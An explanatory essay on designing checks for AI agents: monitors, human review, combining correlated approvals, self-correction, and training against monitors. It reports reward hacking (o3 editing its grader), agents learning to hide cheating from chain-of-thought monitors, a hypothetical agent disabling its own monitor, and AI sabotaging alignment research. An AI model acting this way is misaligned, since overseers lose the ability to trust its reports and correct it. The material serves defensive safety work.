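If the checker cannot tell two situations apart and the action is unacceptable in one of them, it has to refuse the action in both. Suppose the shop wants to refund only goods that customers have sent back. A checker that receives just the amount and order number cannot tell whether the goods were returned, so it would have to refuse every refund. If it can also read the warehouse's record of returns, and that record is accurate, it can approve refunds for the goods that were returned.

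No such record exists for whether an essay misleads. Suppose the shop sells vitamins and asks its agent for an essay on whether magnesium helps people sleep. The agent describes two small trials that found a benefit and omits a larger one that found none. Every sentence is true, but the reader comes away with a false belief. A program can check that the quotations are accurate and that certain claims do not appear. But the same text could be fair or misleading depending on what the agent left out and what readers already believe, so a sound checker that read only the text would have to reject almost every essay.

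The National Academies describe a similar problem with images, where it is unclear how to write a formal specification even for "there is a car in this picture". Bloomfield and Rushby think designers can guard general-purpose systems only weakly for broad properties such as ethics and law. The shop could ask another language model whether the essay is misleading, and this may well be worth doing. But that checker would be as hard to verify as the agent, and the safety argument would again depend on how often both make the same mistake.

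### People as checkers

A person can notice failures that rules and models lack the information to catch. An engineer may remember that the shop promised a customer free returns last week, or ask a colleague what a vague request meant. People also share no weights or supplier with the agent, but they can share its information. An engineer who wrote the task or has just read the agent's persuasive explanation may repeat its mistake. Machines are better at steady attention. A model compares line 900 of a change with line 1 as readily as it compares line 2 with line 1, whereas a tired engineer may skim.

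Human review is the most expensive option per change, and automation can reduce its quality. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine work leaves people with the parts that designers could not automate. They must watch for rare failures and take over when the work is hardest, having lost the practice that the routine work gave them. She also noted that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If one change in 1,000 is bad, an engineer who reviews 20 changes a day would see a bad one about every ten working weeks.

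There is also recent evidence for the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

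A reviewer may also see a problem and stay silent. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) gives the example of organisations where people do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI's decision. In medicine, Lawton and colleagues warn in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* that the usual arrangement can reduce a clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving the clinician legally responsible for the result. The shop would have the same problem if it required an engineer to sign off on 200 changes a day. One sign of this is an engineer who approves long changes within seconds.

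Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify, and gives the example of a pump that lets patients dose themselves with morphine after surgery. The whole system must be safe even if the patient keeps pressing the button. The shop could likewise apply its refund limit to engineers as well as to the agent.

An imperfect AI can still make human review safer if the AI and the human make different mistakes. Suppose an engineer misses 20 of 100 bad changes, and an AI reviewer misses 40 but catches half of the ones the engineer misses. Together they miss 10. If the AI caught only two of the engineer's 20 misses, the pair would miss 18, and the AI would hardly be worth its false alarms.

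That benefit can disappear if the engineer starts to rely on the AI. If its approvals make the engineer skim and miss 40 changes instead of 20, and the AI catches half of those, the pair misses 20, as many as the engineer missed alone. The engineer can guard against this by recording a verdict before seeing the AI's. This takes more time than reading only what the AI has flagged, so the shop might reserve it for changes to payments and customer data.

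### Matching the checker to the failure

The table gives a starting point for each kind of failure, but choosing a particular model still depends on testing with the agent's real failures.

| Kind of failure | Suitable checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An action beyond a limit that people can write down, such as a large refund or excessive speed | Fixed program that the agent cannot alter or override | Ignores any harm within the limit |
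| A slip in work that the agent can normally do | Same-model monitor in a fresh session | Repeats mistakes that come from shared training |
| A technical error beyond the agent's ability | Stronger model, from another family if one is available | Costs more, and may not exist |
| A false belief that the agent acquired in training | Another supplier's model, or a test against real data | The other model may hold the same belief |
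| Possible deliberate action against the overseers | Trusted model, with fixed limits on what the agent can do | The trusted model may not understand complex actions |
| Working code that solves the wrong problem | Person who knows what the users need | Slow, and attention fades when failures are rare |
| Text that misleads without a false statement | Person who knows the subject | May share the writer's assumptions or miss an omission |
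| No verdict, because the monitor is unavailable or refuses | Fixed program that holds the action until a verdict arrives | Delays sound work, and cannot undo harm that has already occurred |

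## Combining several checks

No monitor catches every kind of failure, so the shop will probably use several. Its engineers then need a rule for combining the verdicts into one decision, such as requiring every monitor to approve or taking a majority vote. The best rule depends on which monitors can fail at the same time.

### Layers with holes

Defence in depth means using several protections against the same harm, so that if one fails, another can still prevent or limit the harm. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels of protection for a nuclear power plant, from preventing abnormal operation to protecting the public after radioactive material has escaped. The advisers call the independence of the levels a key element, and single out causes of failure that the levels can share, such as fire and flooding,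 as a threat to that independence.

James Reason's well-known model pictures combined checks as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and harm gets through when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the same picture for AI safeguards.

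*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the number of safeguards can be a poor guide to how much protection they provide together. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

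AI-written programs seem to fall between these extremes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked which techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven, nearly all of them ways of training or building a model:

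- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI's ratings instead, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity that goes with concepts such as honesty.
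- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the combined results.

They then judged whether each technique was vulnerable to each of seven conditions.

| Condition under which a technique may fail | Vulnerable techniques, out of seven |
|---|---|
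| The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | 6 |
| Capabilities grow extremely far or in sudden jumps | 4, and one unclear |
| The model starts to feign good behaviour early in its development | 4 |
| Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly | 4 |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3, and one unclear |
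| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | 2, and one unclear |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt, the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, have nearly identical weaknesses. By this analysis, a developer that used all three would gain little protection over using one. Debate and representation engineering share only the first weakness in the table, so they make a better pair, if developers can combine them at all.

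Dung and Mai ran no experiments, and they call these theoretical judgements highly exploratory. They count a technique as vulnerable if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under the condition, so two techniques can share a weakness and still seldom fail together. Some entries are debatable. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table marks it as safe from both. The shop can still borrow the method by listing conditions instead of products and marking which of its checks could fail under each condition.

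### Which monitors can fail together

Suppose the shop also lets an agent pay suppliers, and five AI reviewers check each payment, which goes through if three approve. If three reviewers read the same outdated record, that one fault is enough to release a bad payment. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures a panel by the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. Here the number is one, and it would still be one if the three reviewers used three different models.

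Adding a sixth reviewer does not help if three approvals are still enough, because the same three reviewers can release the payment. In their paper, He and Yu prove that extra reviewers at a fixed threshold can never raise the number. Their results come from theory and simulation, not from tests on real AI reviewers.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) starts from a list of the sets of monitors that may all be wrong at the same time. The idea comes from distributed computing, where engineers use such lists to design services that keep working when some machines fail. An approval rule is safe if it never lets a bad action through, and live if it never blocks a good one. Both properties hold only as long as the monitors that fail together all belong to one set on the list.

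Zanolini's main example has nine monitors. Each of three model families reads each of three evidence sources, which for the shop could be the supplier's invoice, the shop's accounting record and the supplier's website. The list assumes that one family and one source may fail at the same time. Suppose family A has a shared fault, the invoice is wrong, and the agent proposes a bad payment:

| | Invoice | Accounting record | Supplier's website |
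|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Family B | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
| Family C | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |

Five of the nine monitors approve the bad payment, so a majority vote releases it. Requiring six approvals would block it, but the same two faults could make the same five monitors reject a good payment, leaving only four approvals. The threshold must be at least six to block the bad payment and at most four to release the good one, so no threshold can do both.

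Giving some monitors more weight does not solve this. Choosing one family and one source gives nine possible sets of monitors, and each monitor belongs to five of them. Whatever the weights, the sets therefore hold 5/9 of the total weight on average, so at least one set holds 5/9 or more. A safe vote must refuse when only that set approves, but a live vote must accept when only the other monitors approve, and they hold 4/9 or less, so no weight threshold can meet both requirements.

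A rule that tracks the shared causes works if it refuses a payment whenever one family plus one source could account for all the approvals, and otherwise accepts it. In the table, family A and the invoice account for all five approvals, so the rule refuses the payment. If the same five checks wrongly reject a good payment, the other four approve it, using families B and C to read the accounting record and the website. No single family and source could account for all four approvals, so they are better evidence than the five in the table, and the rule accepts the payment.

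The rule must account for which causes can occur together. If it refused whenever any two causes could explain the approvals, it would block the good payment too, because families B and C together explain all four.

### Twelve monitors and a payment agent

Zanolini then measured which monitors fail together. Four small models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, each read the three sources separately, which made twelve monitors. They checked invented payments, and most tests included an attempt to make them approve a fraud or block a correct payment. Zanolini pre-registered two studies of these monitors, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before querying any model.

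The first study, a pilot, used a single list of failures. Two of the measured sets together contained all twelve monitors, so no rule could be both safe and live, and a pre-registered stopping rule cancelled the larger study planned next. The largest sets that wrongly approved fraud were exactly the three groups of four monitors that shared a source, whereas the largest sets that wrongly blocked correct payments contained eight to ten monitors and spanned families and sources.

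Zanolini therefore kept two lists in the second study. Let A be any set of monitors that may wrongly approve together, R any set that may wrongly reject or stay silent together, and M the set of all monitors. A safe and live rule exists exactly when

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R

In other words, a set from the first list and a set from the second must never together include every monitor. Suppose two such sets, R and A, did. If the monitors in R wrongly reject a good payment, only monitors in A approve it. Those same monitors could wrongly approve a bad payment while the rest reject it. The rule receives the same verdicts in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

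Because each wrong approval had come from monitors that read the same single source, the proposed rule was to approve a payment when the approving monitors have read at least two sources. The second study compared this rule with several ways of counting votes, using new payments and new attacks.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
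| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least five of twelve approve | 0.1% | 33% |
| Majority | 0% | 57% |
| All twelve approve | 0% | 99% |

In the pre-registered comparison, the first two rows differ by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). The difference shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when Zanolini tested the rules on attacks aimed at a model family not used to set those rules. None of these figures are everyday false-alarm rates, because most of the payments were under attack.

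The pre-registered worst-case test failed. One attack made ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments. The two that still approved them read the invoice, and a false invoice could make both approve a fraud. So no rule for combining these twelve monitors can both block fraud and approve correct payments under every attack in the study. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did so.

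Adding a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program that compares the payment with the accounting record, restored the condition. Persuasive text cannot change the program's result, although a false record can still make it wrong. Zanolini had pre-registered this larger group as a secondary test. With this group, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. A suitably weighted vote that included the program could also have been safe and live on the measured sets, so adding the program mattered more for the worst case than which rule was used.

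Tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not pre-registered. Wrong approvals again stayed within one source. The first three models almost never blocked a correct payment unless their own source was false, while DeepSeek often did. For a group of Opus and Astra, neither the two-source rule nor an ordinary two-out-of-three vote made any errors on the test half of the data. Counting sources instead of votes therefore seems to help mainly when an attack can make some but not all of the monitors reject good actions.

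The study covers one artificial task with clear right answers and three records that were independent by design. Zanolini names code changes, checked against tests and a specification, as a kind of task still to be tried.

### An adversary who picks the moment

An intelligent adversary can line up the holes on purpose, whereas the Swiss cheese model assumes they line up by chance. Suppose one of the shop's monitors fails only when the accounting record is wrong, and another fails only when a supplier's service is down. Even if these two events have never coincided, and the monitors' past failures therefore show no positive correlation, someone who can cause both events can cause them on the same day.

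Risk analysts have made this objection about terrorism. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that attackers can study their options before choosing one, and that methods designed for engineered systems do not adequately capture this. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) adds that a thinking adversary makes threats, vulnerabilities and consequences depend on one another. Even the nuclear industry has no guidance on independent levels of defence for security, though it has plenty for safety, according to Gregoire's *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*.

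The objection is right about averages. A low correlation between the checks' misses on past inputs doesn't limit what someone can achieve by choosing the inputs, and neither does a low average miss rate.

The best reply is to list which sets of monitors an adversary could defeat together, instead of relying on the average. A rule that stays safe when any one of the listed sets is defeated is safe however often the adversary tries. The shop then has to ask what an adversary could reach, such as one record or two, instead of how likely a coincidence is. It can often answer this from the system's design. For example, if different staff control the accounting record and the link to the supplier's website, one stolen password should not expose both.

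The objection still partly holds because the list may be incomplete. When Zanolini replayed 18 of the pilot's attacks in the second study, one caused the failure of a set of monitors that was not on that study's list. The two-source rule would still have worked in that case, but only because the remaining monitors happened to read three different sources. A measured list gives only a lower bound on what an adversary can do. The rule also fails if an adversary corrupts two sources, or if two apparently separate records come from the same upstream feed.

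Planning for more powerful adversaries soon requires more monitors. Suppose an adversary can falsify b records and also persuade every AI monitor to reject good payments. The shop then needs 2b + 1 monitors that nobody can persuade, each with its own record, so that b + 1 of them still approve a good payment. For b = 1, that means three fixed programs. Zanolini concedes that three such programs would make AI monitors unnecessary for this task if every source were a structured record instead of, say, an email.

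Correlations still matter for accidental failures. In the second study, about one fraud in 1,000 got through because a monitor outside the corrupted source also made a mistake by chance. A stricter rule requiring two approvals from outside any single source stopped these cases but blocked 13% of correct payments. The shop therefore needs the list for deliberate failures and measured error rates for accidental ones.

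### Setting an approval rule

1. Define a bad action, and estimate what it costs to release one and to hold a good one. Use separate rules for actions with very different costs.

2. Use the checklist for AI safeguards to find what the monitors share with one another. Count records from the same feed as one source.

3. List the sets of monitors that one cause, or one plausible adversary, could make wrongly approve. If one of the sets contains every monitor, no rule is safe until the shop adds a check that the cause cannot reach.

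4. Make a separate list of the sets that could wrongly reject or give no verdict, including through outages and refusals.

5. Combine each set on the first list with each set on the second. If any pair includes every monitor, no threshold will make the rule both safe and live. Add a monitor, remove a shared cause, or accept that a person will have to decide some cases.

6. Approve an action only if no single set on the first list contains all the approvers. Send the rest to a person.

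7. Test the rule on real failures and on good actions, and repeat the test when a model or source changes. Count a missing verdict as a non-approval. The IAEA advisers similarly say that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant without one of them.

For code changes, the shop might use a fresh copy of the agent's model, another supplier's model, and a set of tests written by an engineer who built neither system. The two models may share an error, and the tests may have a gap, so the first list contains the two models as one set and the tests as another. The rule from step 6 is then to approve a change if the tests pass and at least one model approves. If both models are down, or a faulty test rejects a sound change, an engineer has to decide.

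The engineers could instead require all three to approve, which is safer but raises more false alarms. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes, the tests wrongly reject 1%, and these errors are independent. Requiring all three wrongly rejects 1 − 0.99 × 0.95², or about 10.7% of sound changes. The looser rule wrongly rejects 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.05²), or about 1.2%. With 10,000 sound changes a month and 15 minutes spent on each false alarm, the stricter rule takes about 235 more hours of engineers' time each month.

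Requiring a change to pass all three checks also stops more bad changes than requiring it to pass the tests and at least one model. Suppose that of 100 bad changes, two get past all three checks and another six get past the tests and exactly one model. If the agent writes ten bad changes a month, the stricter rule releases 0.2 of them on average and the looser one 0.8. The stricter rule takes about 390 hours for each additional bad release it prevents. That could be worthwhile for code that handles customers' money, but hardly for the text on a button.

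The looser rule holds back fewer sound changes only if the models raise false alarms about different ones. If they always reject the same sound changes, both rules hold back about 6%. A tendency to raise false alarms in certain cases can be specific to one model. In Zanolini's exploratory tests, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the evidence seemed to show traces of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none. The engineers should therefore record which sound changes each model rejects as well as how many.

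## Letting an AI repair its own faults

When a check stops a bad change, or a customer finds a fault that every check missed, someone has to fix it. The AI that made the mistake can usually do this fastest, because it already has the task and the code. The shop might ask it to correct an error in an answer, such as a wrong delivery date in an email, or to fix code or a configuration file. A developer might also use the AI to help retrain the model itself.

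Some of these repairs do more damage than others when they go wrong. A wrong date in a second email misleads one customer, while a wrong fix to the website affects everyone until an engineer reverts it. Retraining can unintentionally change how the model behaves on other tasks, and the developer may not notice for months.

### Correcting an answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) concluded that the difficulty lay in finding mistakes, since models could often fix a mistake once told where it was.

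A little arithmetic shows why a second look can make things worse. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews all its answers. It fixes a quarter of the 20 wrong ones but spoils a tenth of the 80 right ones, so it gains five, loses eight and ends with 77. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and b the share of right answers it spoils, the review helps only when

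f(1 − a) > ba

At 80% accuracy, f has to be more than four times b. At 95% it has to be more than nineteen times b, so a good model needs to be very selective about what it changes. The review also uses computing time that could instead go to generating several fresh answers and taking a majority vote. The 2023 self-correction study recommends comparing the two methods.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct themselves because they don't know better or because they don't use what they know. The experiment put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and kept everything else the same. Tsui's measure of the blind spot is

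1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and it appeared even on very simple sums.

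The likely cause is that people who write example answers for training seldom include a mistake followed by a correction. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples with such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89%.

Tsui planted these errors, so 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models overlook their mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui showed models their own errors, presented as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh session therefore catches some mistakes, but the model may lack the knowledge to recognise many of the others.

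The best models of 2026 reason at length before they answer, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in earlier models of this type. But the ability to self-correct can depend on whether reasoning is turned on. After an error in its own reply, one Qwen model reached the right answer 89% of the time with reasoning on and under 5% of the time with it off. A company that turns reasoning off to save money may lose most of the model's ability to correct itself.

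Researchers still disagree about why the blind spot occurs. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the methods that reduce it do not explain it. Reasoning also doesn't reliably remove the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in models judging their own recent actions. If a model has a false belief about refunds, longer reasoning may well start from that belief.

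### Why an outside signal helps

A test, a proof checker or a measurement can give the model information it lacked when it made the mistake. The 2023 self-correction study cites experiments in which models wrote better code after seeing the results of running it, and checked answers better with search engines and calculators.

In the example with 100 questions, suppose a test flags 18 of the 20 wrong answers and none of the right ones. The model revises only the flagged answers and fixes half of them, which raises the number of right answers from 80 to 89. It fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than before, but the larger gain comes from not changing the 80 answers that were already right.

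A proof checker is an especially strict test. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it rejects a bad repair just as it rejected the original proof. However, it does not check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted, and most of the shop's work involves nothing like a formal proof. For the address form, a useful measure would be how many foreign customers give up at the postcode field, which should fall after the repair.

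Weak tests cause a different problem when an AI is allowed to try again after each failure. Suppose each attempted fix has a 30% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the test, and a 60% chance of failing it. If the AI keeps trying until a fix passes, the engineers will see a passing test every time, but a quarter of the accepted fixes will be wrong, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) is 0.25.

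### When one model writes the code, the tests and the review

Tests help much less if they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose an employee asks the agent to let customers return an order "within 30 days". The shop means 30 days after delivery, but the agent takes it to mean 30 days after purchase. It writes the program, and then three tests, based on that reading.

| Ordered | Delivered | Returned | Program's decision, which the AI's test expects | What the shop wants |
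|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 3 March | 20 March | Refund | Refund |
| 1 March | 3 March | 20 April | No refund | No refund |
| 1 March | 12 March | 5 April | No refund | Refund |

All three tests pass, and together they may well run every line of the program. A copy of the model reviews the change, reads "30 days" the same way, and finds that the code and tests agree. When the third customer complains, the shop asks the agent to find the fault. The agent runs the tests, reports that returns work correctly, and perhaps rewords the refusal message for clarity.

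Suppose the model misreads 2% of requests. If the three pieces of work were independent, all three would contain a misreading about once in 125,000 requests. If one misreading passes into all three, all three are wrong once in 50 requests. The shop could keep a misreading from spreading this way by asking the employee for a worked example with dates before the agent starts. It could also test the program on last month's returns, which its staff have already decided.

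Experiments with AI-written tests show a related effect. In *Rethinking the Influence of Source Code on Test Case Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eleven models a task description and either correct or incorrect code, then asked them to write tests. On one set of small programming problems, about 80% of the tests were right when the model saw correct code, but only 57% were right when it saw incorrect code. On a harder set, the tests caught about 40% of bugs when the model saw correct code and 20% when it saw incorrect code. The models seem to have treated what the code did as evidence of what it should do. An AI that writes tests should therefore work from the specification without seeing the code, although this would not have helped with "30 days".

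The AI should at least do its review in a fresh session, where models are less lenient towards their own code. Repairs should also be as small as possible, because adopted AI suggestions tend to make code larger and more complex, which can make the next fault harder to find.

An AI that can edit tests can make a failing test pass by changing the test, much as OpenAI's o3 edited its own grader in one of METR's records. Configuration files carry a similar risk and often have no tests. If the shop's monitor keeps timing out on long changes, the agent might "repair" it by letting changes through when no verdict arrives, which would stop the alerts but also remove the protection. The agent should never have permission to repair the safeguard that checks it.

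### Passing on a grader's faults

Training lets a developer remove a fault from a model instead of correcting each bad output. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI grades the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that get high grades more likely. Dung and Mai note that this works even when the model and its grader start from the same base model. That is convenient for developers, but such a grader is also the most likely to share the model's faults.

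A grader's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a consistent preference does not. Suppose 10% of the agent's programs hide errors from the user instead of reporting them, and the grader finds these programs tidier. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scores them 0.1 higher than programs that report errors. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of the preferred answer are multiplied by

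e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the difference in score and β is the strength of that penalty. With β = 0.05, the share of programs that hide errors rises from 10% to about 45%. With β = 0.02, it rises to about 94%. A monitor with the same preference would merely miss these programs, but as a grader it makes the agent write more of them.

A developer might prefer a weaker, trusted model as the grader. According to Dung and Mai, nobody has yet shown that AI feedback works when the grader is much weaker than the model it trains. They also worry that a sudden jump in ability between two generations of models could leave the older one unable to grade the newer one. People and tests should therefore grade the faults that matter most, and check a sample of the AI grader's grades for other faults.

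### Training against a monitor

A developer with a good monitor may be tempted to use it in training and penalise the model whenever the monitor catches it cheating. Researchers call getting a high score without doing the task as intended "reward hacking". The model can avoid the penalty by doing the task properly or by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't notice. Training can reinforce either behaviour, because both improve the model's score.

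*CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, had a language model read the written reasoning of coding agents. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the agents' actions and outputs, and even a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents at first. With heavier training, the agents learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, and they continued to cheat.

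Google saw something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the reasoning used related terms, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

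Meanwhile, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

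In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of training any production model, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Researchers are looking for ways to train away cheating without making the monitor unreliable. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from the cheating a monitor detects, but confine the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this removed even cheating the monitor could not detect, though they used only small models and simple monitors.

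A different approach tries to restore reasoning that has become hard to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its output. The reward uses no monitor or labels. It made reasoning more useful to monitors in all three kinds of degraded model they tried, including one that had learned to evade a monitor.

Until such methods work on the largest models, a developer needs at least one monitor that it doesn't use in training. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward isn't enough, because if engineers train twenty versions of a model and release the one the monitor flags least, they may be picking the one that evades it best. They should choose between versions by some other measure and use this monitor only to check the result.

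### Letting AI do alignment research on its successors

Some developers hope that AI will eventually do this research and work out how to make later models safe. *Introducing Superalignment*, published by OpenAI in July 2023, announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run many copies of it, and use them to align much more capable systems. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a target of four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left.

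The argument for the idea does not depend on that team. There are few human alignment researchers, and models improve quickly. If AI speeds up capabilities research but not safety research, safety will fall behind. The results of some alignment research can also be measured. Hu and colleagues could count how often their models cheated before and after training, and the same count could be used to test a method proposed by an AI.

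Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, thinks the approach has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as arguments about how a system will behave in situations nobody can safely test. This work is hard to judge even when people do it. An AI that opposed its overseers could also withhold its best ideas or sabotage the research. Carlsmith suggests automating the more experimental work early and using the results to help with the rest.

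Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, is more pessimistic, and his main worry does not require a hostile AI. He expects that early automated researchers will produce solutions that look good to the people who asked for them but do not work, and that those people will not notice. This is the "30 days" problem on a much larger scale. The model that designs a successor's training may also design its tests and interpret the results, so one mistaken assumption could affect all three.

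The disagreement is ultimately about how much of alignment research people can check without already knowing the answer. I think the case for automation is good where an experiment can prove the AI wrong, but weak where the only check is whether its argument persuades readers. Google's October 2026 safety report found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, but that humans remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. This finding covers AI research in general, not alignment specifically, and describes only one company at a time of fast progress.

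### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have faced a version of this problem since long before language models. A compiler turns readable source code into an executable, the form a computer can run, and most compilers are themselves compiled by an earlier version of the same compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a fault can pass from one version to the next without appearing in any source code. The argument has three steps.

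1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and can carry any amount of extra material along with it.

2. A compiler can retain something that its source code no longer states. Thompson wanted his C compiler to recognise a new symbol, "\v", for a vertical tab. He wrote the tab's numerical code, 11, into the source once and compiled it. He could then replace the 11 with "\v", because the new executable already knew what it meant.

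3. The same method can hide something malicious. Thompson altered the compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations to any new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source, and every later compiler would still contain them.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the login program and passes this behavior on to new versions of itself. An engineer could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect people from a compiler they cannot trust. A company whose AI trains, tests and repairs its own successor has a similar problem, even if nobody deliberately put a fault in the AI.

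### Checking one compiler with another

For years, people thought Thompson's attack was impossible to counter. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect it. The method needs a second compiler, which can be slow, poorly made, or even contain malicious code, as long as none of this affects the test.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a compiler's executable, A, matches its published source code. The engineer also has an unrelated compiler, T, and the source code of A's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced A.

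1. Rebuild A in the way its makers say they built it. If the result differs from A, the engineer does not yet control everything that goes into the build. A corrupted compiler can pass this step too, so it is only a preliminary check.

2. Use T to compile the parent's source code. The result will usually differ from the original parent executable, because different compilers produce different machine code. But both should do the same job, since they come from the same source.

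3. Use the result of step 2 to compile A's source code.

4. Compare the new executable with A, bit by bit.

In symbols, where c(s, X) means source code s compiled with compiler X, the test is whether

c(source of A, c(source of parent, T)) = A

If the two files match, A corresponds to its source code, given the method's assumptions. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T does not reproduce them, the files differ. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

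The method is safer than switching to T, which would mean trusting T completely. As Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, an attacker has to subvert both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. An ordinary defect in T is also likely to show up as a mismatch, which takes up some of the engineer's time but does not make a bad compiler look good.

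A match does not show that the source code is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled. His method would typically not detect this. It only lets people read the source code instead of the executable, which is much harder to read.

### Which conditions AI models fail to meet

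A developer cannot check a language model in this way by having a second model help retrain it, because the method depends on several conditions that hold for compilers but not for models.

- The source has to determine what the program does. A model's nearest equivalent is its training data, training code and settings, and nobody can read these and work out how the model will behave.
- The parent compiler has to produce the same output each time from the same input. Large training runs usually do not, because small differences in timing and rounding change the final weights.
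- Both compilers have to give the source code the same meaning. Two AI models can interpret the same training instructions differently, and no published standard settles which is right.
- The engineer needs an exact comparison. Two good models can give different answers to the same question, so a difference doesn't reveal a fault, and agreement may come from a shared one.
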